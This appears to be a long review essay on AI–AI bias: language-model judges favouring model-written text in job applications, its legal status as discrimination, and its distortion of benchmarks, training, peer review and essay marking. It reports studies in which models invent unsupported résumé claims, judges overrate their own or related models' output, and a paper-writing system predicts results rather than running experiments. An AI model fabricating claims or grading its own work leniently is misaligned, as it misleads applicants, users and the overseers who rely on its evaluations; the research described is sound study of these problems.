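Pagan and colleagues also measured features of the letters, such as length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. They then used 19 of these features in a regression to predict the scores each judge gave when shown only the letter.

Similarity to the advertisement mattered most. On average, a letter one standard deviation closer to the advertisement scored about 0.83 points higher. Readability came next at 0.30. All nine judges gave lower scores to letters with many paragraphs or a neutral tone.

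GPT-4o-mini's letters were the most similar to the advertisement, at 0.59 standard deviations above the average writer's. Its expected advantage was therefore 0.83 × 0.59 = 0.49 points, and its actual advantage was 0.44. The regression also suggests why that advantage vanished once judges could see the CV. They then rewarded similarity to the CV as much as similarity to the advertisement (0.60 each), and GPT-4o-mini's letters leaned towards the advertisement. GPT-5-mini's letters leaned towards the CV, and it moved up to first place. This can't fully explain the rankings, because Llama 3.1 8B's letters also leaned towards the CV and it still came last.

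Some of the reward for matching the advertisement is deserved, because a candidate with the right experience should score higher and will naturally have a letter that resembles the advertisement.

But a writer model can also produce the resemblance by borrowing the employer's words. When writing for weaker candidates, all eleven models followed the advertisement more closely, relative to the CV, and most also used more difficult language. Weaker candidates scored an average of 1.95 on the CV alone and 4.16 on the letter alone. Strong candidates gained less, rising from 4.20 to 6.05.

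The researchers then checked whether judges also responded to some hidden signature of the writer model. When judges saw both documents, the measured features explained the scores almost as well as the name of the writer model did (0.910 versus 0.911). They conclude that a hidden signature would explain little beyond what those features already explain.

That conclusion needs care, because ordinary features can identify a writer. GPT-5 averaged 44 commas per letter, while the next highest model averaged 30. The comma count therefore largely identifies GPT-5's letters, and a regression can attribute to commas the effect of anything else distinctive about GPT-5's prose. The result still makes it unlikely that judges recognise an author by something these features miss entirely, but it doesn't establish that changing one feature, such as the number of paragraphs, would change the score.

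### Rewriting a résumé to match the advertisement

Many screening systems calculate the similarity between each résumé and the job advertisement and rank applicants by that score, rather than by a language model's judgement. An applicant can raise the score by having a model rewrite the résumé to match the advertisement.

*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) simulated what happens when every applicant rewrites their résumé with a model. It used real résumés and job advertisements from before ChatGPT, in eight occupations. Three models with downloadable weights rewrote each résumé ten times in succession, following one of four prompting strategies.

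Rewriting made every résumé look like a better match and made competing résumés more alike. After a single rewrite, more than half of the top five in a pool of 20 had lost their places. A completely random shuffle would have pushed out an average of 3.75 of the five, so the result was closer to a random shuffle than to an unchanged ranking.

A check of every rewritten sentence flagged between 37% and 74% as unsupported by the original résumé. When Pappalardo replaced or removed the unsupported material, nearly all of the improvement in match disappeared, as did the added similarity between applicants.

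Even after this correction, more than a third of the original top five lost their places. Checking the facts in a résumé would therefore not restore the old order, because rewording true statements also changes the similarity score. But the old order was not necessarily right. A well-qualified applicant who described her work in unusual terms would have ranked low before rewriting and might deserve to move up.

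How often models invent things depends on the instructions and on what counts as an invention. In *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026), models without safeguards produced between 2.48 and 5.36 detected inventions per résumé, such as technology that didn't exist at the time of the job. Combining prompts with automatic checks reduced this to between 0.04 and 0.24. The test covered only 25 fictional résumés and counted only the kinds of error its detectors were built to find. Chen and Xiao's automatic check passed 505 of 510 résumé versions, but it checked mainly for missing facts and newly added skills, so an inflated sentence about an existing skill could have passed.

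### When a tailored application stops being a signal

Tailoring a letter to one job used to take time and some understanding of the work, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Economists call such a letter a signal. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, explain that signals often carry information to the extent that people differ in the knowledge and effort they need to produce them. If a model can tailor anyone's letter in seconds, employers can no longer use a good letter to tell careful, capable applicants from the rest.

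In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied this question on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. Written proposals mattered there because clients had little else to judge freelancers by. Galdin says a client receives around 60 applications within a few minutes (quoted in Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*).

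The two economists used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. According to Stehlík's summary of their result in *Making talk cheap* (2025), clients hiring for coding jobs paid a premium for tailored applications before AI writing tools spread, but not afterwards. Pagan and colleagues cite the estimate that high-ability workers are hired 19% less often as a result. That figure comes from an economic model that compares hiring with and without informative applications, not from a count of good freelancers who lost work after ChatGPT appeared.

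Clients on Freelancer.com had apparently learned to discount tailoring, while the model judges in Pagan and colleagues' experiment rewarded it more than any other feature of a letter. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible explanation is that a client who sees sixty well-tailored proposals notices that tailoring has become common, whereas a judge that scores one application at a time has no others to compare it with. If so, an employer who uses a model for the first round of screening may start rewarding tailoring again when it no longer helps distinguish between applicants.

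Giving AI to employers as well doesn't necessarily repair the loss. A 2025 study by Emma Wiles and John Horton, which Pagan and colleagues also cite, found that giving generative AI to both sides of a labour market increased the number of applications without making matching more efficient. More applications with less information in each would give employers more reason to automate the first round of screening.

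Even a judge with no preference for model-written text can't detect a difference between applicants that their letters no longer show. Employers would have to look for it elsewhere, for example in work samples or interviews.

### Tests of screening products

Commercial screening products have been tested at least once for a preference between CVs written by people and CVs written by models. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Both scored CVs written by ChatGPT above CVs written by people. But the test was small, and it did not separate the effect of authorship from the effect of tailoring CVs to the job.

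Two staff members at Privacy International, a campaign group, acted as the candidates, one for a legal post and one for a technical post. Each wrote a plain CV and also had ChatGPT produce one. They sent each version to ten identical job listings.

On Talenteria, the technical candidate's own CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, while the ChatGPT version scored 4.57 nine times and 4.4 once. For the legal post, the candidate's own CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23. Privacy International reports that the best ChatGPT score was 3.67 points higher than the worst human one, but comparing these extremes overstates the typical difference. Still, judging by the published figures, the ChatGPT version never scored below about 8.7, which is higher than any of the human CV's scores.

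Manatal scored the technical candidate's own CV at 28% eight times out of ten, but gave the ChatGPT version scores as different as 55% and 78%. The text of each version did not change between scorings, so the product's inconsistency could decide some applications.

The ChatGPT CVs were visibly worse as documents. They left out the names of employers and universities, and the technical one had an unfilled placeholder for the degree. A recruiter would probably have rejected them as unfinished.

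The ChatGPT CVs' high scores may have little to do with who wrote them. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that ChatGPT received the entire job listing and an instruction to create a CV from it, while the staff wrote a "bare-bones" CV. The ChatGPT version therefore contained far more of the employer's words. A person who copied phrases from the listing might have done just as well.

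Talenteria (2026) replied that its product doesn't intentionally favour AI-written CVs, and that a heavily tailored CV may look better aligned because it has more matching terms. The explanation about matching terms agrees with Pagan and colleagues' regression, but it is a rather uncomfortable defence, since those terms raised the score of a CV that listed no degree. Talenteria added that the test had used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation, and that the product now uses GPT-5 models and more specific scoring criteria. Manatal did not reply.

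Studies with better access to deployed systems have addressed other questions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's algorithms. They looked for racial disparities and for applicants rejected by every employer they applied to, and found more such applicants than would be expected if employers had decided independently.

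The finding about shared algorithms also matters for writer models. In Pagan and colleagues' data, judge models given the whole application agreed only weakly about which model wrote the best letter. An applicant whose letter one judge rates poorly therefore has a reasonable chance with another, unless all the employers use the same judge.

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool that a Dutch academic jobs platform uses to suggest the order in which a committee reads CVs. Before the committee has labelled any CVs, the tool ranks them by similarity to the advertisement and by matching keywords. A language model wrote all 300 CVs in the test, so the audit could not compare human and model authors.

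A screening tool could score highly on a test built from model-written CVs without understanding much about the candidates. In the first collection, the model had written longer CVs for better candidates, so sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates at the top. When Mohammadi and colleagues had a model write new CVs of similar length, counting mentions of the publication venues named in the advertisement separated good candidates from bad almost perfectly.

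Auditors can't easily check whether an employer's past decisions favoured human or model writing, because they don't know which applications a model wrote. *Corpus and Baselines for Distinguishing Authentic, AI-Generated, and AI-Enhanced Resumes* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on 420 résumés, divided equally between human-written, AI-written and AI-improved ones. Originality classified 55.7% correctly and Writer 25.0%, while random guessing would average 33%. A classifier trained for this task reached 95.29%, but it may not work as well on résumés written by newer models or taken from other sources.

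A correspondence audit avoids the problem because the researchers send the applications and know who wrote them. To improve on Privacy International's test, they would need many candidates, with the same facts in every version of a candidate's CV. To separate the effect of tailoring from that of authorship, a person and a model would each write one version after seeing the advertisement and one without seeing it. If the product still scored the model's CV higher when both writers had seen the advertisement, matching the employer's words would no longer easily explain the difference.

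## Is this discrimination against humans?

Laurito and colleagues argue that AI–AI bias can amount to discrimination against humans as a class. This description fits best when AI agents compete with people for business. In hiring, where all the applicants are people, the bias disadvantages those who write without a model. US and EU employment law doesn't treat how someone writes as a protected characteristic, but a preference for model-written text could still be unlawful if it mostly hurt a group the law protects.

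### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges choose the model-written description more often than human readers do.
2. This preference is unjustified, because authorship has no bearing on the quality of the thing described.
3. Choices like these affect who sells a product, publishes a paper or gets a job.
4. People therefore lose opportunities because a person wrote the text, whatever the merits of what they offer.

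The experiments test only the first two steps, and the evidence is strongest for products. The last two steps are predictions about markets, since no real seller or applicant took part.

The argument also uses a narrow definition of discrimination, which requires a fault in the decision itself. A reasonable-looking rule that happens to exclude more people from one group would not count as discrimination, although such a rule can be unlawful under US employment law.

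### A price for taking part, or a closed market

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways in which the bias could harm people on a large scale. In the one they call conservative, models remain assistants. Companies use them to sort applications and offers, and the assistants favour whatever a leading model helped to write. Anyone who wants a fair chance then has to pay for such a model. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax". It harms people who can't pay, and also those who can, because they are spending money only to avoid an assistant's mistake.

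At present this tax probably depends more on time and skill than on money, because free chatbots can write a fluent cover letter. But judges in the product experiment favoured GPT-4's descriptions more strongly than GPT-3.5's, so a weaker free model might give applicants only part of the advantage.

In the more speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own behalf, and only they or the companies that own them have access to the best models. If judges favour text by those models, the agents will increasingly do business with each other. People can't solve this by adopting the same tools, because nobody will sell them access.

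"Discrimination against humans" literally describes this closed market, where people lose business to machines. Under a gate tax, however, people who don't use a model lose to other people who do.

### Can people simply switch?

If people who write unaided are at a disadvantage, they can start using a model. The Saudi newspaper Okaz quotes Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the study, as advising anyone who suspects that an AI will evaluate their work to run it past an AI first and get the AI to like it.

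The option of using a language model doesn't make the treatment fair. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, an applicant named Lakisha could have received more callbacks by calling herself Emily, but the employers would still have been discriminating. However, she would have had to hide who she was, while most people give up little by letting a chatbot polish a career summary. The comparison is closer for someone who objects to using AI or whose writing style is part of their identity.

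People also don't have equal access to models or equal skill in using them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research by Daepp and Counts, which found more use of ChatGPT in urban areas and among people with more education and higher socioeconomic status. Chatbots have spread since then, so the gap may be smaller now. But an applicant still needs to know how to instruct a model and when to distrust it, for example when it adds a qualification they don't have.

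Another objection is that the style may give an employer useful information. A company that wants staff who work well with AI has some reason to value a good model-written letter. But a judge should reward the style only if the employer wants it to, and only as far as the letter predicts how someone will work, which it does less well as more applicants use models.

Even an accurate inference can be unfair. An employer who rejects women because women leave the job sooner on average is discriminating, even if the average is correct. Most people would object less to an inference from someone's prose, because applicants can change their prose and employers have always judged it. The objection that employers gain useful information is therefore stronger for writing style than it would be for sex or race.

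### Can a judge discriminate against a group it doesn't recognise?

The judges in these experiments didn't know who had written the texts, and models are bad at working it out. A judge may therefore disadvantage human writers without representing them as a group. This is compatible with Laurito and colleagues' definition, which concerns the pattern of choices. An employer who rejects applicants from certain postcodes can likewise exclude mostly Black applicants without thinking about race.

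The judge's choices probably depend on style, which does not always show whether a person or a model wrote the text. The judge would presumably prefer text by a person who naturally writes like GPT-4 to text by a model imitating a hurried seller.

In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) discusses a similar puzzle: when is a decision based on something correlated with race a decision based on race? Most approaches try to identify the causal effects of race and then distinguish between them. Hu argues that this fails and that a constructivist theory of race can solve the puzzle. On such a theory, race is a product of how a society classifies and treats people. Some facts that correlate with race may then be part of what makes someone a member of a racial group, so a decision based on them can be a decision based on race.

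This approach gives only weak support to the charge of discrimination against humans, because uneven prose is common in human writing but isn't what makes someone count as human. The charge of discrimination is stronger when the bias is against a dialect, because a shared way of speaking often helps to define a social group.

Laurito and colleagues leave open whether AI–AI bias is partly a bias against particular social groups. Human texts sometimes contain signs of the author's class, race or nationality, and model-written texts contain fewer of them. They cite Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. If such signs explain why the judging models prefer model-written text, the preference will be strongest against people who already face discrimination. Researchers could test this by collecting descriptions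 from people of different backgrounds and comparing how often each group's text loses to a model's version.

### Favouring AI as a subject

A preference for text written by models is different from a preference for AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested eleven models for the second by asking them for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place.

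That might be good advice, so they also compared the models' salary estimates with US government records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI-related jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2% on average, but the AI-related jobs in those pairs actually paid 2.7% more.

This bias can't explain the results of Laurito and colleagues, because the two texts in each pair described the same item. In a real pool of applicants, it could add to AI–AI bias. A bookkeeper with "AI" in her job title might rank above Ines even if both had written their own summaries.

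When texts are labelled as written by a human or a model, models tend to favour the one labelled as human, so neither preference is evidence that models are loyal to other models.

### Do small disadvantages add up?

Laurito and colleagues expect even a moderate bias to do serious harm over time. They quote the economists Kevin Lang and Ariella Kahn-Lang Spitzer, who wrote in *Race Discrimination* (2020) that "discrimination works as a system", because unfair treatment in one institution can worsen a group's position in others. Suppose someone who writes unaided is 10% less likely than an equally good rival to succeed at each of three steps: getting an internship, getting the job it leads to, and getting a promotion. Their chance of getting all three is about 73% of the rival's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

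The paper mentions several other ways the harm could grow. People who lose work have less money to invest, AI agents that prefer each other may form business networks without people in them, and employers may treat the resulting gaps as evidence against the people who fell behind.

Lang and Spitzer were writing about race, which applicants can't change. Someone who starts using a language model escapes the bias in later applications, so the disadvantage should accumulate less, although missing out on earlier jobs may still hold them back.

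Competition could also limit the harm. The economist Gary Becker argued that biased employers lose out under perfect competition, because rivals can hire the good workers they reject. Laurito and colleagues note that bias can persist in later economic models with less perfect markets. Automated hiring may be one such market, since a rival may use the same language model to judge applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools, mostly from the same few vendors.

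### Which traits US law protects

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability, genetic information and age for people aged 40 or over. Being human and writing without a model are not protected grounds. An employer may prefer polished prose, or even require applicants to use a chatbot, unless this discriminates on a protected ground. These laws deal with how employers treat one worker or applicant compared with another, so they are also little help to people who lose business to AI agents.

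New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it doesn't cover how applicants wrote their applications. A tool could reject every application written without a language model and still pass if all groups used models at the same rate. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers who break the law risk civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

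### When a way of writing stands in for a protected trait

US law also restricts practices that look neutral but exclude a disproportionate share of a protected group. This is called disparate impact, and an applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended it. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Rewarding polished prose would be easier to defend when hiring a copywriter than when hiring a warehouse worker.

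A common test is the four-fifths rule, which flags a practice if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose a judge advances 40% of applicants who used a model and 20% of equally good applicants who did not. If 80% of one group used a model and 40% of another did, their selection rates are:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%

The ratio is 28/36 = 0.78, so the rule flags the judge, even though the judge treats the two groups alike once we account for who used a model. If the judge advanced 30% of the unaided applicants instead of 20%, the ratio would be 0.89 and the rule would not flag it. The rule flags the judge only when the judge's preference and the difference in model use between the groups are both large.

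The result also depends on which jobs the auditor pools. Stanford HAI reports that in Bommasani and colleagues' study of 4 million applications, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied for positions where the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their racial group. Pooling all the positions made the disparity disappear. A preference for model-written text could go unnoticed in the same way if it affected only some occupations.

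The evidence of a link to model use is strongest for income and education, but federal employment law protects neither. They matter legally only through their correlation with protected traits such as race. Age could matter directly if older applicants use chatbots less.

The effects on applicants with different language backgrounds or disabilities are harder to predict. National origin is a protected trait, and a model judging applications might mark down second-language English. But people writing in a second language may also have the most to gain from a model and use it more often. A dyslexic applicant might likewise benefit from a chatbot's corrections, while someone with another disability might find the chatbot hard to use. No published study seems to have measured whether the preference for model-written text disadvantages any of these groups in hiring.

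### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US test of how disparate-impact law applies to AI screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system without success. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the intentional discrimination claim but allowed the disparate-impact claim. Workday denies wrongdoing.

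Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because it was plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In March 2026 the judge also ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

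The plaintiffs rely on proxies, although they don't allege a preference for model-written text. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which they say could have indicated his race. HR Dive (2026) reports that the judge dismissed another plaintiff's disability claim because it didn't describe how the software discriminated. The plaintiffs then amended it to say that the tools used information such as career breaks and medical leave, which often go with health conditions. A claim that writing style is a proxy would probably need a similar explanation.

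In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that the data from the case don't include applicants' ages. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

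A claim about model-written text would be even harder to prove. Applicants would need to know whether a model had screened them, which of them had used a model to write, and how that use related to a protected trait. Employers rarely know who used a model, and detectors are unreliable.

Applicants also can't count on the federal government to bring such a case. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before the order, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue, and some states are adding rules. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot use AI's involvement as a defence against a discrimination claim.

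### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system. These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

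EU employment directives prohibit discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists language, social origin and property, which are closer to the ways people who use a model probably differ from people who don't. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, so an applicant can't easily rely on it against a private employer.

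The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. An LLM judge that picks the weaker candidate because a model wrote that candidate's summary is inaccurate, whether or not its mistakes disadvantage a protected group. A regulator might therefore be able to act against a strong preference for model-written text without showing that it is discrimination.

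## What does the bias do where models grade and train other models?

A bias of a few points can decide which of two similar models ranks first. A model trained on another model's text also picks up some of the style that the other model rewards. Models that review papers or grade essays seem to reward model-like prose too, though in real peer review most of the apparent favouritism is leniency towards weak work. The preference is weak or absent when a model only needs a fact from the text.

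### When a few points change a ranking

Suppose developers A, B and C each enter a system in a benchmark and supply a judge. Each judge scores its own developer's system 4 points too high and has no other bias.

| System | Deserved score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 62 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 63.3 |
| B's | 60 | 60 | 64 | 60 | 61.3 |
| C's | 50 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 51.3 |

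Judge B puts B's system first because its 4-point lift exceeds the 2-point gap. Judge C is just as biased, but C's system is 10 points behind and stays last. The lift also couldn't reverse the order of two systems from the same family, since both would receive it. Averaging the judges restores the right order here, but only because each family has one judge. If a second model from B's family replaced judge A, B's system would average 62.7 and A's 62.

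Scores at the top of a real leaderboard can be just as close. Awuni and colleagues compared their average same-family lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between the top ten systems in a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges chatbots' answers. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours, and the median gap was 1.09 points. Their judges didn't rescore those systems, so this only compares sizes. In their own data, switching from an equal mix of judge families to a different mix changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Even an equal mix may not be fair, because the lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. With one judge from each of four families, Gemma would keep an advantage of 1.25 points over Llama.

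A judge can also agree well with people overall and still distort a ranking. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had three models grade other models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human graders, but it clearly favoured solutions by OpenAI models. Family preference doesn't explain all the results, since Claude 3.7 favoured OpenAI's solutions by 8.1%, while o3-mini, another OpenAI model, gave them 3.7% fewer points. Choosing the most capable judge doesn't guarantee fair grading either. Yang and colleagues found that when models compared answers of nearly equal quality, stronger models often favoured their own at least as much as weaker ones did.

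The distortion can be much larger when a system includes the judge that scores it. Dietz and colleagues showed this with the 2024 entries to TREC, a series of evaluations for search research. They reordered each entry's results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate documents' relevance. Human assessors' ratings confirmed that this improved the results. But when Umbrela was also used for scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ratings. The two sets of scores differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original entries.

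### Passing on a taste through training data

Developers often train a new model on text by an existing one. If the existing model then judges the new one, it is judging prose modelled on its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured the resulting bias.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. Both student models started without chatbot training, to reduce the risk that they had already learned another chatbot's style. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on 1,305 questions from two benchmarks.

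Let WR(i, i) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when its own teacher judges, and WR(i, j) the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. The student's advantage simplifies to:

(WR(i, i) − WR(i, j)) / (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j))

A student that wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does has an advantage of 20%. The preference leakage score is the average advantage of the two students. A difference in quality alone shouldn't raise the score, because both teachers judge the same answers.

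| The two teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other's is. The score rises only when two judges disagree, so GPT-4o and Llama could score near zero because they favour the same answers, even if neither is fair.

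The bias persisted through an extra generation of training. When one of the Mistral students wrote the training data for a new student, the score was still 19.3% to 22.3%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Teachers passed on much less of their preferences when they only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices, with a score of 5.2%. This is reassuring for developers who use a judge only to select training examples, although Li, Sun and colleagues tested it with just one pair of teachers. When they mixed a teacher's answers with text from other sources, the score rose with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

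The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' text. Given two answers, they identified their student's between 29.8% and 52.0% of the time. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the teachers had influenced their students' text in detectable ways. Some of that influence was stylistic, since rewriting the answers to remove stylistic differences reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run with a newer Gemini judge.

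Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. The three Vicuna chatbots were trained on data from OpenAI's models. They ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. With only three models, a difference this small could easily be chance.

### When a model marks its own revisions

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a shorter loop, in which a model writes a text, criticises it and rewrites it. The model keeps a rewrite only if it scores the new version higher. The paper reports up to ten rounds of this on translation, mathematics and writing with required words.

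For translations from Yoruba to English, a graduate student scored 50 examples per model before and after the ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4 rated its translations 8.06 points higher than the student did at the start and 14.6 points higher at the end. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.62 to 17.6 points. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

One sentence described 4-month-old mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4's version described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed some wording but kept both mistakes. The human score stayed at −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

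This gap can grow even if the model's preference for its own prose doesn't. When a judge's scores are unreliable, the version with the highest score tends to be one that the judge has overrated, whoever wrote it. The same problem affects training examples. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points when it wrote one per sentence, but when it wrote 32 and kept the one it scored highest, it overrated that one by 20.9 points. A developer who trained a model on translations selected this way would be training it to repeat the judge's mistakes.

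Another test points more directly to style. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated translations by a separate system. After they paraphrased these translations, the scores they gave rose relative to the true quality, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as improvements. When a program with access to a correct translation pointed out the errors, the models' revisions did improve the translations.

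### Scientific papers and student essays

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. A DeepSeek reviewer preferred the model's paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, it accepted 78% of the model's papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores differed by only 0.28 points, but many papers were close to the pass mark.

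The model-written papers had an unusual defect because the system that wrote them saved time by predicting its experimental results instead of running the experiments. When people compared 15 of the pairs, they judged the human paper better 56.7% of the time and the model's paper better 33.3% of the time. But Li, Gu and colleagues had picked the pairs with the largest gaps in the model's scores, so people and the model may disagree less across all 100 pairs.

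The polishing test is better evidence that reviewers reward style. When a model reworded 40% of the human papers' text without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also preferred model-written papers, which suggests AI–AI bias more than a DeepSeek reviewer's preference for its own prose.

The results differ in real peer review. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews a language model had helped to write. The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

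| | Review without detected model help | Review with model help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected model help | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Paper with model help | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Reviewers who used a model seem to favour papers written with a model's help by an extra 0.38 points. But when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper written with and without a model, the effect fell to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers who used a model were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and papers written with a model's help were more often weak.

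Fully automated reviews show how misleading this can be. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human ratings in the table by 2.35 points for papers with model help and by 1.38 for the others. It would seem to favour model-written text by almost a point, even though it rated every paper the same. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three newer models did give accepted ICLR 2026 papers higher ratings than rejected ones, though they still used a narrower range than people.

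The two main studies are compatible because they tested different things. Li, Gu and colleagues had models review papers written entirely by a model. In Sharma and colleagues' main data, people decided the ratings, and a paper counted as model-assisted if the estimated share of model text was above 15%.

There is less direct evidence for essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading systems marked more than 750 student essays and matched the degree class given by human markers only about half the time. The researchers say the systems reward "style over substance", but they tested accuracy, not whether authorship affected the marks. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language models used for automated scoring tend to rate GPT-written text above human writing.

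Human readers can also score model-written text higher. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, report that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave 24 model-written essays an average of 71.8 out of 100 and six school students' essays an average of 53.4. Spelling and a suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The school students' essays had the best or joint-best averages for creativity and natural Korean phrasing. A model that applied the same marking guide correctly might therefore give model-written essays higher marks without any AI–AI bias.

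A preference for polished prose would affect some students more than others. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two model graders marked essays down severely for informal or non-native phrasing, but that such phrasing made little difference to marks in mathematics.

### Finding an answer in a text

Many chatbots answer questions by retrieving relevant passages and writing a response from them. If a model preferred its own passages, it might ignore correct information written by people. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using 2,000 real questions and human-written passages that contained the answers. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase the passages.

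GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both rated the paraphrases above the originals when asked to rate general quality. When asked to rate how well a passage answered the question, GPT-3.5 had no significant preference, but Llama 2 still favoured the paraphrases. Each model then answered questions using a human passage and one of its own. If both passages were correct, neither model consistently relied on its own. If the human passage was correct and the model's own was false, the models relied on the human one 67% to 81% of the time.

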